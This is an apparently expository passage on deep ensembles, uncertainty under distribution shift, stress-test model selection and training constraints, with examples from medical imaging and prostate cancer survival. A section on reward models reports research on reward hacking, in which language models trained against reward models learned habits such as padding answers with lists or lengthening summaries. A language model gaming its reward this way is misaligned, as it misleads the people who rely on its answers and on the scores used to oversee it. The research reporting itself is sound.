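Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the standard method for building a deep ensemble. They train every network on the whole training set, each with its own random starting weights and data order, and recommend using five networks. They also tried giving each network a random resample of the data, which on average contains only about 63 per cent of the original examples, but this made the results worse.

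Averaging cancels only the errors that the networks do not share. Suppose that each network's error has variance σ² and that the errors of any two networks have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of M networks is then

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M.

Averaging five networks reduces the error variance by 80 per cent if their errors are independent, but by only 40 per cent if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of networks can reduce the variance by more than half.

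On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2 per cent for one network, 19.1 per cent for an ensemble of five and 18.7 per cent for an ensemble of ten. They also measured the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others). It fell from 0.317 with one network to 0.280 with five and 0.275 with ten.

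Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, show that an ensemble's Brier score equals its members' average score minus the variance of their predictions. If V is the variance across all possible seeds, the expected score of M networks is therefore

B_M = B₁ − (1 − 1/M)V.

With V = 0.0465, this formula matches the ImageNet scores to three decimal places for every ensemble size from one to ten. It implies that five networks achieve 80 per cent of the possible improvement, and that an unlimited number would lower a single network's Brier score by only about 15 per cent, to 0.271. The remaining 0.271 comes from errors the networks share and from ambiguous images.

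### Disagreement as a warning

A hospital could accept an ensemble's diagnosis when the networks agree and send the photograph to a dermatologist when they don't. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), on separating real astronomical detections from false ones, uses the average of the networks' probabilities as the prediction and their standard deviation as a measure of its uncertainty.

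Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested whether such warnings work on inputs unlike the training data. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them letters, for which every answer is wrong. The ensemble's predictions became less confident as they added networks. The networks disagreed more about letters that looked unlike any digit and agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

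Ensemble uncertainty has also worked as a warning in a physics application. *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (2025) trained an ensemble on data from a system with one particular frequency. The ensemble's uncertainty almost always rose as the frequency moved away from that value.

### Performance under shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with several other ways of estimating uncertainty. The image tests used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with 16 types of distortion, each at five strengths. The ensembles were the most accurate, and under stronger distortions they were also the best calibrated. An ensemble of five networks provided most of the benefit. Ensembles also did best on news articles and on most tests with advertising data, though another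 method beat them on handwritten digits.

Ensembles were still far from reliable. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the distribution shift increased, and good calibration on held-out data did not guarantee good calibration on shifted data. Temperature scaling, a common method, adjusts a network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data. It worked well on that data and under mild shifts, but its calibration error grew considerably under stronger ones.

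An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in a single network. The change improved neither its accuracy nor its calibration under medium and strong distortions.

Abe and colleagues came to a different conclusion by comparing ensembles with larger networks that performed equally well on held-out data. For example, an ensemble of four ResNet-18s had almost the same Brier score as one larger network, both on CIFAR-10 (0.084) and on the newer CIFAR-10.1 (0.210). The ensemble and the larger network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

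The two studies are compatible. Doubling a network's filters may not be enough to match an ensemble, and Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to do so can be difficult. They claim that if a single network does match the ensemble on held-out data, the ensemble has no further advantage under shift. In their tests, ensembles followed the same line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy under shift as single networks did, even when an ensemble combined different architectures. Ensembles could still scatter less around that line, which would matter to an engineer whose candidate models all have the same held-out score.

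Abe and colleagues also questioned how much disagreement between networks adds to a single network's uncertainty estimate. Networks disagreed more on shifted images, but each network was also less confident on those images. When the individual networks were equally unsure, they disagreed nearly as much on ordinary images as on shifted ones. Abe and colleagues therefore warn against treating disagreement as a reliable measure of uncertainty. Their comparisons cover whole test sets, so they could miss a small group of images on which some networks are confidently right and others confidently wrong.

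Later results vary by application. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of five neural networks that learn from linked data, such as connections between users. The ensembles were hardly better than a single network at estimating uncertainty, with or without a shift. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) used ensembles to predict El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, in simulated climate data. The ensemble's lead over a typical single network grew as the simulated climate warmed. One possible reason for the difference, based on the Brier formula, is that averaging can't help much when the networks already make nearly the same predictions.

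### Averaging or choosing?

Averaging several members of the near-optimal set is a safe way to improve performance on held-out data, because every member performs well there. D'Amour and colleagues argue that this does not hold under a distribution shift, where some members generalise badly. An average that includes them may be worse than a single well-chosen model.

Suppose an ensemble contains two skin-lesion models that classify by outline and three that classify by size. For a small, ragged melanoma, the outline models each give a 90 per cent probability of cancer and the size models each give 10 per cent. The average is 42 per cent, so the ensemble misses the melanoma at a 50 per cent threshold. The ensemble's squared error is 0.34, which is lower than its members' average of 0.49 but much higher than an outline model's 0.01.

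The benefit of averaging therefore depends on how common good models are. If each run has an 80 per cent chance of producing a model that uses outline, an ensemble of five has a 94 per cent chance of containing at least three such models, enough to recognise the melanoma. If the chance per run is only 40 per cent, the ensemble's chance falls to 32 per cent, which is worse than the 40 per cent chance with a single model. At least one of the five would still use outline 92 per cent of the time, so an engineer who could identify that model would do far better to deploy it alone.

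D'Amour and colleagues averaged groups of different sizes from their 50 ResNet-50 networks and compared the results with the best single network. Averaging more networks substantially improved accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and also raised it on the stress tests. But it took more networks to beat the best single one on the stress tests than on ordinary photographs, and the number needed was higher where the networks varied more. On pixelated images, where they varied most, even the average of all 50 did not beat the best one.

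If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 50 networks would have scored about 25 per cent on those images, against an average of about 20, so comparing the ensemble with that network sets a high standard. Held-out accuracy did not identify the best network, so without a suitable stress test, an engineer's realistic alternative to the ensemble is a network picked more or less at random.

D'Amour and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by averaging only the models that satisfy the application's requirements. In the melanoma example, an engineer would discard the size models and average the two that remain.

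Disagreement among the models can also help when their average is wrong. The five probabilities in the example have a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, which would be a clear reason to send the photograph to a dermatologist, who could correct the ensemble's answer.

### When every member makes the same mistake

That warning disappears if all five models classify by size. Suppose that, for the same melanoma, they estimate the probability of malignancy at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 per cent. The average is 10 per cent and the standard deviation is only 1.4 points, so all five models agree on the wrong diagnosis and the ensemble gives it high confidence.

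Adding more networks may help if some training runs produce models that use outline instead of size. If 90 per cent of runs produce models that use size, there is a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that all the models in an ensemble of five do, but only a 12 per cent chance with 20. Even then, a few models that use outline would hardly change the average prediction, though they might disagree with the others enough to give a warning. If training always produces a model that uses size, adding more seeds will not reveal the problem, but deliberately training the models to differ might.

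The risk is greater when a system's own decisions change its inputs. *Better Calibrated, Better Planned* (2026) studies fleets of uncrewed boats that map oil spills. A model estimates the unmeasured parts of the map, and its uncertainty can determine where the boats go next. In the training data, a median of 22 per cent of the measured locations lay on the spill, but fleets guided by neural networks took 49 to 82 per cent of their measurements there. As that share rose, the ensembles' errors on the unmeasured parts grew, yet their average uncertainty fell as measurements accumulated. Evidential deep learning, another way of estimating uncertainty, was robust to this shift.

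### Reward models

Developers create a similar shift when they train a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People first compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. If r(x, y) is its score for answer y to prompt x, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer y₂ to y₁ is

σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)),

where σ converts any number into a probability. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This changes the kinds of answers the reward model receives and can exploit its errors, which researchers call reward hacking.

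In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested whether ensembles prevent this. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, up to three billion weights, and fine-tuned each copy with five seeds, giving 25 reward models per size for each task. At the largest size, the models predicted which of two summaries people preferred with an average accuracy of 71.4 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

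The reward models had similar accuracy but ranked answers differently. In one test, a language model wrote 16 candidate answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time. Random picks would differ 94 per cent of the time, so the models agreed more often than chance. The chosen answers scored much lower with reward models from other pretraining runs than with reward models from the same run. When the team trained the language model with reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of its answers diverged further.

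The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predictions. Two reward models can therefore add different constants to their scores for the same prompt, which makes the median or minimum of those scores meaningless. To make the scores comparable, Eisenstein and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

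They then compared single reward models with ensembles of five, using each to pick the best of several summaries. The win rate is the share of prompts for which a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original language model.

| Reward model (largest size) | Win rate on summaries (%) |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3 |
| Five models, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3 |
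| Five models, different pretraining seeds | 90.0 |

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, was not trained on that data and also favoured ensembles over single models. Its judgements confirmed the advantage of different pretraining seeds for choosing summaries, but showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble for choosing a chatbot's answers.

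Ensembles with different pretraining seeds were also the least prone to reward hacking in reinforcement learning, but they did not prevent it. Training a chatbot to be helpful raised the share of its answers that contained lists to about 50 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. Rewarding factual accuracy instead produced shorter summaries that left out numbers, and ensembles helped little. In each case, the ensemble's members rewarded the same habits, so averaging their scores did not remove the incentive.

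Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the language model's answers far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Coste and colleagues had earlier been more optimistic about ensembles, but they used synthetic preference labels. Using different pretraining seeds is also expensive, and the largest models in the Eisenstein study were small by 2026 standards.

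### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much computation per prediction as one network. Averaging the networks' weights instead produces a single network that needs no more computation than any one of them, but this works only if the networks are similar enough.

A network with two hidden units can compute |x| by adding their outputs. One unit outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and the other outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. Swapping the two units gives a second network with the same predictions. But the units' input weights are 1 and −1 in the first network and −1 and 1 in the second, so averaging them gives two zeros, and the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

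Averaging two networks' weights has nearly the same effect as averaging their predictions if the weights are close enough that the output changes almost linearly between them. For weight averaging to work more generally, the networks should lie in the same basin of the loss. Starting from the same pretrained weights makes a shared basin more likely but doesn't guarantee it, as McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies show. Engineers can check by measuring the averaged network's loss on held-out data.

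This condition also limits the protection weight averaging can offer. BERT copies in the same basin tended to share a rule, so averaging their weights would probably do little to correct it. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on weight-averaged reward models has used only models with the same pretraining, whereas the ensembles that helped most in their own experiments had different pretraining seeds.

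## Can stress tests pick the right model?

An engineer may have ten models that are equally accurate on held-out data, but only some of them work well on the data they will be used on. The engineer would rather find a good one than average all ten. A stress test can help if the models differ in the behaviour that matters and the test measures that behaviour.

### From a requirement to a chosen model

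The ten retinal models of D'Amour and colleagues varied more in performance on a camera type absent from their training data. A clinic might want such a model to "work with new cameras", but that requirement is too vague to test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* recommends expressing such a requirement as a contract, an explicit statement about the model's behaviour that a test could prove false. For example, the clinic might require the model to classify at least 85 per cent of the new camera's photographs correctly. It might also require that, among patients with an estimated risk of 20 to 30 per cent, between 20 and 30 per cent have the disease.

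The engineers then collect photographs from the new camera, have specialists label them, and randomly divide them into a selection set and a confirmation set. They keep all photographs of one patient in the same set, because a model that is right about one eye will often be right about the other. The engineers train ten candidates, check that their held-out scores are practically equal, and test all ten on the selection set. They test only the best candidate on the confirmation set, and if it fails there, the clinic does not deploy it.

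### How much selection can gain

If the candidates' true scores on a stress test follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of ten will on average score 1.54σ above the mean. The table applies this to two values of σ from earlier experiments, 2.4 points for ResNet-50 copies on pixelated photographs and 0.257 points for Jordan's ResNet-18 copies on sketches.

| Candidates | Expected lead of the best (standard deviations) | Lead on pixelated photographs (points) | Lead on sketches (points) |
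|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.0 | 0.6 |

Training 100 candidates instead of ten takes ten times as much computation and adds only 2.3 points on pixelated photographs. Selection also fails if the pipeline never produces a good model. McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies averaged 19 per cent on sentences with subject and object swapped, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The best of ten would score roughly 45 per cent, still worse than guessing.

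These figures assume that the engineer measures every score without error. If measurement noise has a standard deviation of s, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(σ² + s²), and on average only a share σ²/(σ² + s²) of the winner's measured lead is real. The expected gain from ten candidates is therefore

1.54 × √(σ² + s²) × σ²/(σ² + s²) = 1.54σ × σ/√(σ² + s²).

With a noise level of 1 point, the gain on sketches shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 points, which is hardly enough to justify nine extra models.

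D'Amour and colleagues had 287 photographs from the new camera, which would leave 143 for selection. Suppose the candidates' true accuracy on this camera averages 85 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 points, and any two candidates disagree on 10 per cent of the photographs. The noise is then √(0.10 / (2 × 143)), or 1.9 points. The winner will score about 4.2 points above average, but its true accuracy will be only about 2.2 points above average. The engineers therefore can't use its score on the selection set to estimate its accuracy.

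The confirmation set gives an unbiased but rough estimate. With 144 photographs, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 5.5 points either way, which is too wide to show that a model with a true accuracy of 87 per cent meets the 85 per cent requirement. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,070 photographs.

### Success on one test barely predicts success on another

D'Amour and colleagues found little sign that some candidate models were more robust overall than others, which would have made selection easier. Among their 50 ResNet-50 and 30 BiT models, every confidence interval for the correlation between performance on two types of image corruption included zero. Given the sample sizes, the observed correlations were therefore no stronger than about 0.28 for ResNet-50 and 0.36 for BiT.

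The language inference experiment had more data, with 100 BERT models and 12 stress tests. Several tests came in two versions, one with the kinds of text used in training and one with other kinds. The table shows some of the rank correlations.

| Stress tests compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes, in familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text | 0.8 |
| Antonyms, in familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text | 0.8 |
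| Negation and word overlap | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Sentences of unequal length, in familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text | 0.3 |
| Spelling mistakes and antonyms | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| HANS and any other test | −0.1 to 0.2 |

The strong correlations are between two versions of the same test. The negation and word-overlap tests are probably correlated because both add a meaningless phrase to a sentence. HANS also tests for a word-overlap shortcut, but its correlation with the test called "word overlap" was only about 0.2, so tests with similar descriptions may not measure the same weakness.

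If two tests have a correlation of r, choosing the best of ten candidates on one test raises the expected score on the other by 1.54r standard deviations. That is 1.2 standard deviations for r = 0.8 but only 0.15 for r = 0.1. An engineer who picks a model for its resistance to spelling mistakes is therefore choosing almost at random when it comes to antonyms.

The chance that any candidate passes every stress test falls quickly as tests are added. Suppose that half of all candidates pass any one test and that the results are independent. With three tests, one candidate in eight passes them all, so a group of ten has a 74 per cent chance of including at least one such model. With five tests, the chance falls to 27 per cent. If selection is instead based on the average score across four independent tests, the model with the highest average among the ten is expected to be only 0.77 standard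 deviations above the mean on each test.

The best model can also differ between hospitals. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* trained varied sets of models on Camelyon17, the collection of tumour images, which has two shifted test sets from different hospitals. The best model on one test set was typically not the best on the other. A small labelled sample from the same hospital was much more informative than the other hospital's test set. When the researchers set aside 1 per cent of the second test set, fewer than 1,000 images, accuracy on that sample had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the test set.

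This figure is probably too optimistic for ordinary model selection. The models were deliberately varied, so their scores differed by far more than the sampling noise. Models that differ only in random seed would be harder to rank. Many images in Camelyon17 also come from the same slides, so a sample can closely resemble the rest of the test set without representing future patients.

### Training candidates to differ

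Changing the seed may never produce a model that uses the right feature. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) showed this with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the pictures was enough to predict the label. The researchers then tested the models on collages in which only one picture matched the label. All 32 ordinary models relied on the digit and did no better than chance when the matching picture was one of the other three.

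Their remedy uses input gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in each part of the input. If ∇gᵢ(x) is model i's gradient at training example x, they add a penalty of

λ Σ ∇gᵢ(x) · ∇gⱼ(x)

over all pairs of models and all training examples, where λ sets its strength. The penalty is large when two models respond to the same parts of the input. With it, the best of 32 models scored 82 per cent when the house number mattered, 69 per cent for clothing and 61 per cent for vehicles. Models trained specifically on each of these pictures scored 90, 77 and 69 per cent.

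The gain was smaller on a standard set of photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings, where the models were trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. The best of 64 models averaged 84.2 per cent across the four styles with the penalty and 82.9 per cent without it. Teney and colleagues picked the best model using the test labels, so these figures show what perfect selection could achieve, and engineers with a small selection set would do worse.

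Training models to differ can also produce useless diversity. In *Predicting Is Not Understanding*, many models trained with only a penalty on similar gradients relied on one or a few pixels each. An image has so many pixels that models can satisfy this penalty without learning anything that matters in real photographs. The researchers therefore added a second penalty for sensitivity to changes that rarely occur in natural images, using unlabelled examples to learn which changes are rare. With both penalties and some further training, the best of eight models on each collage test averaged 84.8 per cent, close to the 85.5 per cent of models trained for each test. On Camelyon17, the best model's accuracy at the second test hospital rose from 68.4 to 82.5 per cent. Both results assume perfect selection of the best model.

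*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) compares predictions instead of gradients. Its method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more final layers, called heads. Each head learns to label the training data correctly, while a penalty discourages the heads from giving related answers on unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used. For example, if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, one head can learn to recognise the animal and the other the background. The two heads then give different answers for unlabelled photographs of cows in the desert.

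Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would disagree with it completely while using the same feature. DivDis therefore minimises the mutual information between the answers a and b of two heads,

I = Σ p(a, b) ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where the sum covers all pairs of answers. This is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. A further penalty can stop a head from giving nearly every unlabelled example the same label.

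To choose a head, the engineer labels the examples on which the heads disagree most, usually 16 of them, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Sometimes the labels are unnecessary, because a person can see which part of an image each head responds to.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of water birds and land birds after removing every training picture with an unusual background. On the worst combination of bird and background, accuracy was 7 per cent with ordinary training and 82 per cent with DivDis. Choosing between two independently trained networks in the same way gave 36 per cent, so most of the improvement came from making the candidates different. On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4 per cent at the new hospital.

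Other results were weaker. In chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, DivDis raised the AUC for patients without a chest drain only from 0.717 to 0.737. On celebrity portraits, its accuracy for the worst group was 55 per cent, while an existing method reached 81 per cent. But that method needed group labels for tuning, and its accuracy fell to 41 per cent without them.

A handful of labels is enough only when the candidates are very different. Lee and colleagues prove that, with N heads and a gap of Δ between the error rates of the best two,

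m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

randomly chosen labels are enough to find the best head with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For two heads 50 points apart and δ = 0.05, this is about 35 labels. For ten ordinary copies whose best two are one point apart, it is about 120,000. The formula is cautious, and labelling only the disagreements takes fewer, but the contrast explains why 16 labels would rarely identify the best of several seeds.

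Without labels, it is hard to choose between models using scores they calculate for themselves. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that adjust to unlabelled images during use by making their own predictions more confident. Five runs with different seeds ended with almost the same average uncertainty, but their accuracy on blurred images ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 per cent. The most confident run had the second-lowest accuracy. Instead of choosing one model, Shamsi and colleagues train several varied copies and average their predictions.

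### Reusing a stress test

A team that repeatedly uses the same stress test to choose models will eventually select for luck. In the retinal example, the noise was 1.9 points. Even if all the candidates were equally good, the best of ten would appear 2.9 points better than average, and the best of 100, tested over ten rounds of development, would appear 4.7 points better. A confirmation set protects against this only if the team does not use its results to choose the next model.

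Researchers across a whole field can make the same mistake. Teney and colleagues cite a review in which methods for handling new image styles lost their advantage once researchers could no longer tune them on shifted data. To check their own selection, Teney and colleagues took the model that did best on paintings and tested how well it detected horses and people in a separate collection of photographs. Its AUC was 79.7 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent for the best model trained without their penalty. This is some evidence that the model was better and that its score on paintings wasn't just luck.

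D'Amour and colleagues recommend developing good practice for building tests around each application's requirements, instead of relying on standard benchmarks. New tests also make overfitting harder, but someone has to collect and label the data for each one.

### When retraining is too expensive

Few teams can train a large language model from scratch ten times, so most would repeat only the fine-tuning, which leaves less variation to select from. In D'Amour and colleagues' BERT models, the pretraining seed accounted for 17 per cent of the variance on HANS and 51 per cent on one spelling test. If those shares held, models that differed only in fine-tuning would have about 91 and 70 per cent of the full standard deviation (√0.83 and √0.49), and the gain from selection would shrink in proportion.

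Diverse training can further reduce the computation needed. DivDis shares nearly all of one network between its heads, and each training step takes about twice the usual computation. Teney and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of a shared network and ran all their experiments on a laptop. Sharing a network works only if it already extracts the right features. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* found that final accuracy on Camelyon17 depended heavily on the choice of pretrained network.

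### External validation in medicine

Medical researchers use the term "external validation" for testing a model on patients from another place or period. TRIPOD, a 2015 checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, covers it, and D'Amour and colleagues cite the checklist as one of the standards that made stress tests part of medical evidence. The 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI, extends to machine learning. Under the update, authors should report how the evaluation data differ from the development data in healthcare setting, eligibility criteria, outcome and predictors, and give performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.

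TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline, so researchers can follow it without doing an external validation, as long as they make clear what they did. A validation also applies only to the model they tested. If the manufacturer retrains the retinal model with a new seed, the earlier results on the new camera no longer establish how well the product works with that camera, even if its held-out accuracy is unchanged.

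## Can added constraints settle the choice?

A stress test compares models after training, whereas a constraint builds a requirement into training so that fewer unsuitable models remain in the near-optimal set F*. In the epidemic example, measuring the infectious period would narrow the choice in the same way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* recommends adding similar constraints in machine learning, based on the requirements of each application.

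Engineers can exclude every model that violates a requirement, or they can penalise violations. With a penalty, training minimises

R_P(f) + λΩ(f),

where Ω(f) measures how badly model f violates the requirement and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Removing an input

The simplest constraint is to withhold an input. D'Amour and colleagues tried this with their kidney-injury model, some copies of which relied heavily on the timing of blood tests. A model trained without the timestamp performed identically on held-out data. This result, which they call preliminary, suggests that a model does not need the timestamp to predict well on these records, where kidney injury was about equally common at all times of day.

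However, a model without the timestamp may still infer the time of day from the combination of blood tests that staff ordered. Held-out performance could therefore stay the same either for this reason or because the model does not use the time of day at all. Repeating the stress tests on the new model would help to distinguish these explanations. Removing the timestamp may also discard useful information, since kidney function varies over the day.

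### Requiring a prediction to rise or fall

Sometimes a model uses a useful input in an implausible way. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, studied this with records of 85,432 US prostate cancer patients who had surgery or radiation. They used XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, to predict from 23 features whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment.

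The team asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. The team kept the features on which a majority agreed and discussed these with its main clinical collaborator. This produced nine features for which a higher value should never raise predicted survival: age, a score for other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, two grades of how abnormal the cancer cells look, and the blood level of PSA, a protein that often rises with prostate cancer.

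The researchers then set one feature to the same value for every test patient, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for each possible value. For an unconstrained model trained on 68,345 patients, average predicted survival sometimes rose with the stage of the original tumour, the PSA level and the secondary cell grade. Some of these increases occurred at values that were common in the data, so a shortage of patients can't fully explain them. The method also creates some unrealistic patients, such as those with an advanced tumour but an early overall stage, which may partly explain the increases.

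XGBoost can enforce the expected direction by rejecting any tree branch that would violate it. If no tree's output rises with PSA, the sum of the outputs can't either. The constrained model followed the expected direction and had the same AUC as the unconstrained model, 0.77. With 17,087 test patients, the standard error of each AUC is about 0.004, so any loss of accuracy was probably small.

Vallon and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random sets of each size. The constrained models did better with 100 or 200 patients, and equally well with more. The two kinds of model gave more similar predictions as the training sets grew, but the predictions still differed. With more than 200 patients, the constraints therefore changed individual patients' predictions without measurably changing overall performance. All the test patients came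 from the same database as the training patients, so the study does not show that the constrained models would do better elsewhere.

The team also tested whether clinicians could give feedback by choosing between models, as people do with a chatbot's answers. Six clinicians each compared charts for 36 patients. The charts showed the five features that most influenced each model's prediction. The clinicians preferred the constrained model 47.7 per cent of the time (confidence interval 41.2 to 54.2), no better than chance. They chose it more often when the two models' explanations differed more (p = 0.031), which Vallon and colleagues take as early support for this kind of feedback. But the overall result gives little reason to expect that training on these choices would have favoured the constrained model, and the team did not try it. The constraints came entirely from the survey and the discussions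 that followed.

### Penalties and extra examples

An engineer can also penalise a model for relying on a named feature. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed training models under constraints on their explanations in 2017. For skin lesions, the engineer could mark the pixels that contain surgical ink and add the penalty

Ω(f) = Σ m_j (∂f/∂x_j)²,

where m_j is 1 for an ink pixel and 0 for any other. The penalty discourages the model from responding to small changes in the ink. It doesn't guarantee that the output will stay the same when the ink disappears altogether, so the engineer would still need to compare photographs with and without ink, as Winkler and colleagues did.

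Engineers can use data augmentation to express a requirement through examples. To discourage a language model from linking professions to gender, for instance, they can copy training sentences and swap words such as "he" and "she". Webster and colleagues used this method along with dropout in 2020. They found that models based on BERT can rely less on gendered correlations with little or no loss of accuracy, a result D'Amour and colleagues cite.

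Engineers can also label examples on which the candidate models disagree and add them to the training data. The skin-lesion models that use size and outline disagree on a fifth of the second clinic's photographs, so a dermatologist would have about 200 to label in every thousand. If these small, ragged melanomas made up 5 per cent of the training data, the size model's error rate on the new mixture would be 9.75 per cent, against 4.75 per cent for the outline model, so the size model would no longer be near-optimal.

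Labelling only the examples on which the candidates disagree can't reveal mistakes they all share. McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies nearly all failed on passive sentences, so an engineer using this method would rarely label one.

### When does a constraint cost accuracy?

D'Amour and colleagues argue that if underspecification is the main problem, adding constraints should not reduce held-out accuracy. Let C be the set of models that satisfy a constraint. The cost of the constraint is

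Δ = min R_P(f) over C − min R_P(f) over F.

If F* contains a model that satisfies the constraint, Δ is at most the small margin within which risks count as equal. The claim then follows almost directly from the definition, as long as training can find such a model. The timestamp and prostate results fit the claim, but a few successes aren't enough to establish how often suitable models exist.

The argument does not hold when the failure is structural. A doctor who marks a lesion with ink may know something the photograph does not show, such as how the lesion has changed. Suppose that 4 per cent of the hospital's photographs show melanomas that look harmless but have ink around them. A model that ignores ink will miss these melanomas, so its held-out accuracy may be four points lower than an unconstrained model's. But if the software examines patients before a doctor marks anything, the unconstrained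 model will miss them too and lose its four-point advantage. In a more extreme case, on Camelyon17, higher held-out accuracy correlated with lower accuracy at the new hospital.

Measuring how much a constraint reduces a model's performance can help engineers diagnose a failure, especially if they also stress-test the required behaviour.

| Held-out accuracy with the constraint | Stress-test result | Likely explanation |
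|---|---|---|
| About the same | Better | The data left the behaviour open, and a suitable model was available |
| About the same | No better | The constraint had little effect, or the model uses a substitute for the forbidden cue |
| Lower | Better | The failure is probably structural |
| Lower | No better | The requirement may be wrong, or the constraint may have made training harder |

Engineers should compare several seeds with and without the constraint, because a difference between two single runs may be due to chance. If the constraint is a penalty, they should also try several values of λ, because a strong penalty can reduce accuracy by making training harder, even if a suitable model exists.

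A constraint can also help when every seed fails in the same way. If a model constrained to ignore ink is as accurate as the others, the failure came from a bias in training towards ink and was not structural.

### Wrong requirements and missing ones

Domain knowledge can be wrong, and a constraint based on it then builds the error into every model. Vallon and colleagues tested this by reversing all nine constraints, so that predicted survival could never fall with age or a more advanced cancer. The models with reversed constraints performed significantly worse at every training-set size. Testing on held-out data can therefore reveal a false constraint when the constraint contradicts a strong pattern in the training distribution.

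Held-out data are much less useful for checking a requirement that is false only for rare inputs. Suppose an expert insists that small lesions are never cancerous. Enforcing this rule would lower accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points at the first hospital but by 20 points at the second clinic. An engineer who accepted the rule because it barely lowered accuracy at the first hospital would repeat the original mistake of relying on held-out accuracy.

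A correct constraint also leaves other behaviours open. The prostate models had constraints on nine of their 23 features, and none of these constraints determined how a model should compare surgery with radiation. Suppose an application has five independent requirements and half of all candidates meet each one. Enforcing one requirement raises the share of candidates that meet all five only from 1 in 32 to 1 in 16. Each further constraint takes expert time, and Vallon and colleagues suggest building a shared library of accepted clinical relations to reduce this work.

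### Keeping several solutions

Sometimes nobody can state the missing requirement, and the data from the new setting have no labels. The method that Shamsi and colleagues proposed in July 2026, averaging several varied copies, is meant for this situation. It applies to test-time adaptation, in which an image classifier adjusts some of its weights as new images arrive. The usual aim is to reduce the entropy of its predictions,

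H = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. Entropy is low when the model is confident, whether or not it is right. With two classes, a 99 per cent probability of melanoma and a 1 per cent probability both have an entropy of 0.056. Minimising entropy therefore can't determine which answer is correct.

The method adapts K copies of the classifier, usually three. All the copies start from the same weights and adjust only their normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. Together they minimise

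(1/K) Σ ℓ(X; θ_i) + λΩ(θ_1, …, θ_K),

where ℓ is the entropy loss of copy i on the new images X, θ_i contains its adjustable weights, and Ω discourages the copies from becoming alike. One version of Ω penalises copies for responding to the same changes in an image, much like the diversity training of Teney and colleagues. The paper's formula for this version has a minus sign that would reward similar responses, contrary to its own description. Other versions push the copies' predictions or weights apart.

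The table gives average accuracy over 15 types of strong image corruption. The best single-model method differs between rows.

| Network and test | No adaptation (%) | Best single-model method (%) | Three copies, averaged (%) | Three copies with the gradient penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, one image at a time | 29.9 | 60.6 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
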